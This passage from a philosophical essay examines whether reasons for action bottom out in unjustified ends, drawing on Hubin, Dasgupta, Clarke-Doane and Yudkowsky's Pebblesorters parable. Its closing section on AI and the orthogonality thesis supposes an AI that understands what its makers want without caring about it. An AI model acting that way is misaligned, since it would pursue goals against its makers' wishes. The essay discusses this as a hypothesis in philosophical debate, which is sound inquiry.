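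Together, these claims imply that practical reason never endorses anything. Korsgaard thinks a Neo-Humean can avoid this only by adding that people ought to pursue their ends. But that requirement of reason wouldn't come from anyone's desires. Hubin suspects that the same worry lies behind Quinn's example of the radio man. Korsgaard and Quinn both accept that reasons can pass from ends to means, but they want to know how there could be a reason for the end in the first place.

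Hubin rejects the second claim, and uses an old debate about law to explain why. A parking rule may be legally valid because a council made it using powers granted by a statute, and the statute may be valid because parliament passed it properly. Eventually we reach a basic rule about what counts as law. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that this rule must itself be valid, and said that people presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought it was a mistake to ask whether the basic rule is valid, since it is the test of validity within a legal system. In his view, it has this role because people accept it. He compared the question to asking whether the metal bar in Paris that was then the standard for the metre was itself correct.

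Hubin thinks that ultimate ends are like Hart's basic rule. Calling an act rationally advisable for someone means that it stands in the right relation to that person's ultimate ends. The ends themselves are facts about the person's psychology and are neither advisable nor inadvisable. On this view, the Pebblesorter fails no test when she can't say why she cares about correct heaps, because the test applies only to what she does for the sake of them.

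Hubin worries that a theory of reasons could make it impossible for anyone to go wrong. He compares this to the king in *The Little Prince*, who makes sure that everyone obeys him by commanding only what would happen anyway. The king promises to order the sun to set, then looks up the time of sunset in an almanac. Similarly, if preferring something simply meant choosing it, people's choices would always match their preferences. Hubin imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold is in the Jacuzzi and pays to go to the sauna, then the pool, then back to the Jacuzzi. He has had a pleasant evening, but his behaviour alone doesn't distinguish him from the victim of a money pump, who also ends up where he started and $3 poorer.

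The theory becomes more demanding once we separate what people value from what they do. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She avoids arguments because she thinks this will help, but her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. By Amelia's own values, she should stop avoiding arguments. Similarly, if Biko wanted his heap to be correct, he had failed by his own standard, however much he and his followers admired it.

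Hubin admits that his account makes reasons less impressive than many people expect. Someone can recognise that the law gives her a reason to act and still think this is unimportant in deciding what to do. Similarly, saying that an act serves a person's ends is not an unqualified recommendation. Hubin would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. He thinks we can advise people from many points of view, and that the one based on a person's ends is of special interest because it is made up of that person's own values. If someone doesn't find it interesting, Hubin has no argument to change their mind.

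This is a good answer to the regress, because it identifies a kind of justification that can properly end in something unjustified. But it relies on defining one kind of advice, and we could define others. A Pebblesorter, for example, could tell us what we should do to increase the number of correct heaps. Hubin can argue that his kind of advice deserves more attention because an agent has a special relationship with her own values, but he doesn't claim that this settles how she should act.

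### Interests, interests* and ought-twin

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raises this kind of question against objectivists too. He defends practical nihilism, the view that no standard for deciding what to do is privileged. Suppose we say that people should do what is in their interests. We can define a rival notion, interests*, by which people should sometimes act differently. For example, a man's interests* might be the same as his interests, except that pain on Mondays counts for more.

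Dasgupta concludes that an objectivist can't privilege a person's interests over his interests* by appealing to realism alone, the view that facts about them exist independently of what we think. There are such facts about both. If the objectivist says that serving the person's interests is valuable, we can reply that serving his interests* is valuable*.

Practical nihilism resembles a view that Hambly (2024) calls normative pluralism in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*. Pluralists accept truths about what a person ought to do according to some standpoint, such as morality or self-interest, but deny that there are truths about what the person ought to do independent of any standpoint.

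Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a similar challenge while granting almost everything a realist wants. Timothy Williamson holds that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, but asks us to imagine two communities with different concepts. In one, people ought to kill one person to save five. The other is guided by a different property, ought-twin, and people there ought-twin to let the five die. Members of both communities could know every truth about both properties and agree on all the facts, yet still act differently. A visitor who knew all this would still have to decide which property to be guided by.

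We would be in the visitor's position if we learned everything there is to know about the Pebblesorters. Yudkowsky advises doing what is right because it is right. Clarke-Doane accepts that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do, but adds that we ought-twin to be guided by what we ought-twin to do. Appealing to either standard therefore leaves open which one to follow. Discovering which property the English word "ought" refers to wouldn't help, since that is a fact about English and doesn't settle whether to kill anyone.

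Clarke-Doane considers four replies on Williamson's behalf:

- *People can know what they ought to do without feeling motivated to do it.* Clarke-Doane answers that the challenge isn't about motivation. The visitor may be perfectly willing to act and still be unsure which standard to use.
- *Ought is a more natural property than ought-twin.* A natural property, roughly, is one that reflects a real division in the world, as "green" does and "green or more than a mile away" doesn't. But Matti Eklund imagines two communities that call different foods "tasty". If all the food that one community likes happens to contain a certain chemical element, its word may pick out the more natural property, but that doesn't give it better taste in food.
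- *Ought-twin doesn't exist.* Even if ought were the only property of its kind, we could ask whether to be guided by it.
- *Knowing what one ought to do is the same thing as settling what to do.* Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is a factual relation, there will also be a relation of settling-twin. If it means making a practical commitment, then what ends the deliberation is the commitment, not a piece of knowledge.

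This last possibility suggests his own solution. Non-cognitivists think that judging that one ought to do something is more like deciding than like believing a fact. A decision does settle what to do, because it ends in an intention, and a person can't both kill the one and not kill him.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need to know truths about what we ought to do. To decide to rescue a drowning child, a passer-by has to know that the child is drowning and that she can help, but she doesn't need to know that helping would be good.

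If Clarke-Doane is right, our concern for people and the Pebblesorters' concern for heaps both guide action through a commitment that no further fact could replace. This doesn't mean we should be indifferent between the two, because unlike the shopper with two identical cans of soup, we care a great deal about which we get.

### What an objectivist can say

An objectivist can answer that defining a new word doesn't create a competing reason. The child's drowning counts in favour of helping her. We can define a relation, counting-in-favour*, that holds between a child's drowning and walking away, but this gives nobody a reason to walk away. Clarke-Doane would say that it gives them a reason*, and the objectivist would say that reasons* don't matter. Neither can persuade the other without assuming what is in dispute.

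The objectivist can also point out that the challenge applies to beliefs. Suppose a standard of evidence* agrees with ordinary evidence about the past but supports the opposite predictions about tomorrow. Few people would conclude that expecting the sun to rise is no more reasonable than expecting it not to. Clarke-Doane says his challenge covers every kind of ought, including oughts about belief. If so, anyone it convinces is relying on a standard of reasoning that has no special status according to the same challenge. This doesn't refute the argument, because its defenders may be using standards their readers already accept. But it suggests that the challenge is no more of a problem for values than for our beliefs about everything else.

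*Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) defends realism about natural properties against a parallel challenge. Many philosophers think it is better to describe the world in terms of natural properties such as green than Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Dasgupta replies that theories about properties like grue have "shmvalue", a counterpart of the value that realists see in their own theories. Sider thinks this threatens the objectivity of ordinary facts only if we misunderstand what objectivity is. An objectivist about reasons could hope for a similar defence. But Clarke-Doane grants that the facts are objective, so someone deciding what to do may want more than objectivity.

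These replies don't explain what is wrong with sorting pebbles. A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *The Bedrock of Morality* tries to explain it by comparing morality with counting. The commenter claims that human morality approximates objective truths about well-being and cooperation, as human counting approximates truths about numbers. On this view, a creature that cares most about prime-numbered heaps isn't doing morality, just as someone who recites "one, two, seventeen, six" as sheep enter a fold isn't counting. The commenter also calls morality a "Good Move".

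But the Pebblesorters' judgements track objective truths too, since they are usually right about which numbers are prime. Cooperation would be useful to them, because large heaps take many workers and wars waste effort. That gives them a reason to keep their promises for the sake of the heaps, but no reason to value anything more than the heaps. Yudkowsky already agrees that sorting pebbles isn't morality.

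A better objectivist reply is that the difference between 37 pebbles and 38 is no reason to care about one heap more than the other. It doesn't matter to the pebbles, whereas the difference between agony and comfort matters enormously to whoever feels it. The objectivist is then criticising the Pebblesorters for drawing an arbitrary distinction, as Parfit criticised the man with the one-mile limit. If a Pebblesorter breaks her leg, the objectivist will say that everyone has a reason to help her, even neighbours who would rather work on their heaps. Most people will agree. The neighbours may not, but objectivists don't claim that the truth about reasons will persuade everyone.

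### Would a cleverer Pebblesorter stop?

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is partly about AI, and commenters disagreed about its implications. One took it as a warning not to assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the correct morality by itself. Another argued that an AI able to communicate with its makers would naturally end up with values like theirs, and that a very intelligent one would soon see that the Pebblesorters liked primes. Someone replied that human readers can also tell that a heap of 8 is incorrect, but don't devote their lives to building correct heaps. Similarly, an AI might understand what its makers want without caring about it.

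The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that an AI might master human moral philosophy and never use it to question a goal such as making paperclips, but denies that this is obvious. Some objectivists go further and argue that if there are truths about what is worth pursuing, a mind clever enough to learn advanced mathematics would learn them too. They think it would then give up making paperclips, just as it would give up indifference to future Tuesdays.

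An objectivist can hold that intelligence improves an agent's structural rationality, by helping it remove conflicts among its beliefs and aims, without making it respond to objective reasons. Many different sets of values are coherent, so an agent that starts far from the truth may become more coherent without getting any closer to it. A brilliant Pebblesorter could understand everything humans have written about happiness and still value only prime-numbered heaps.
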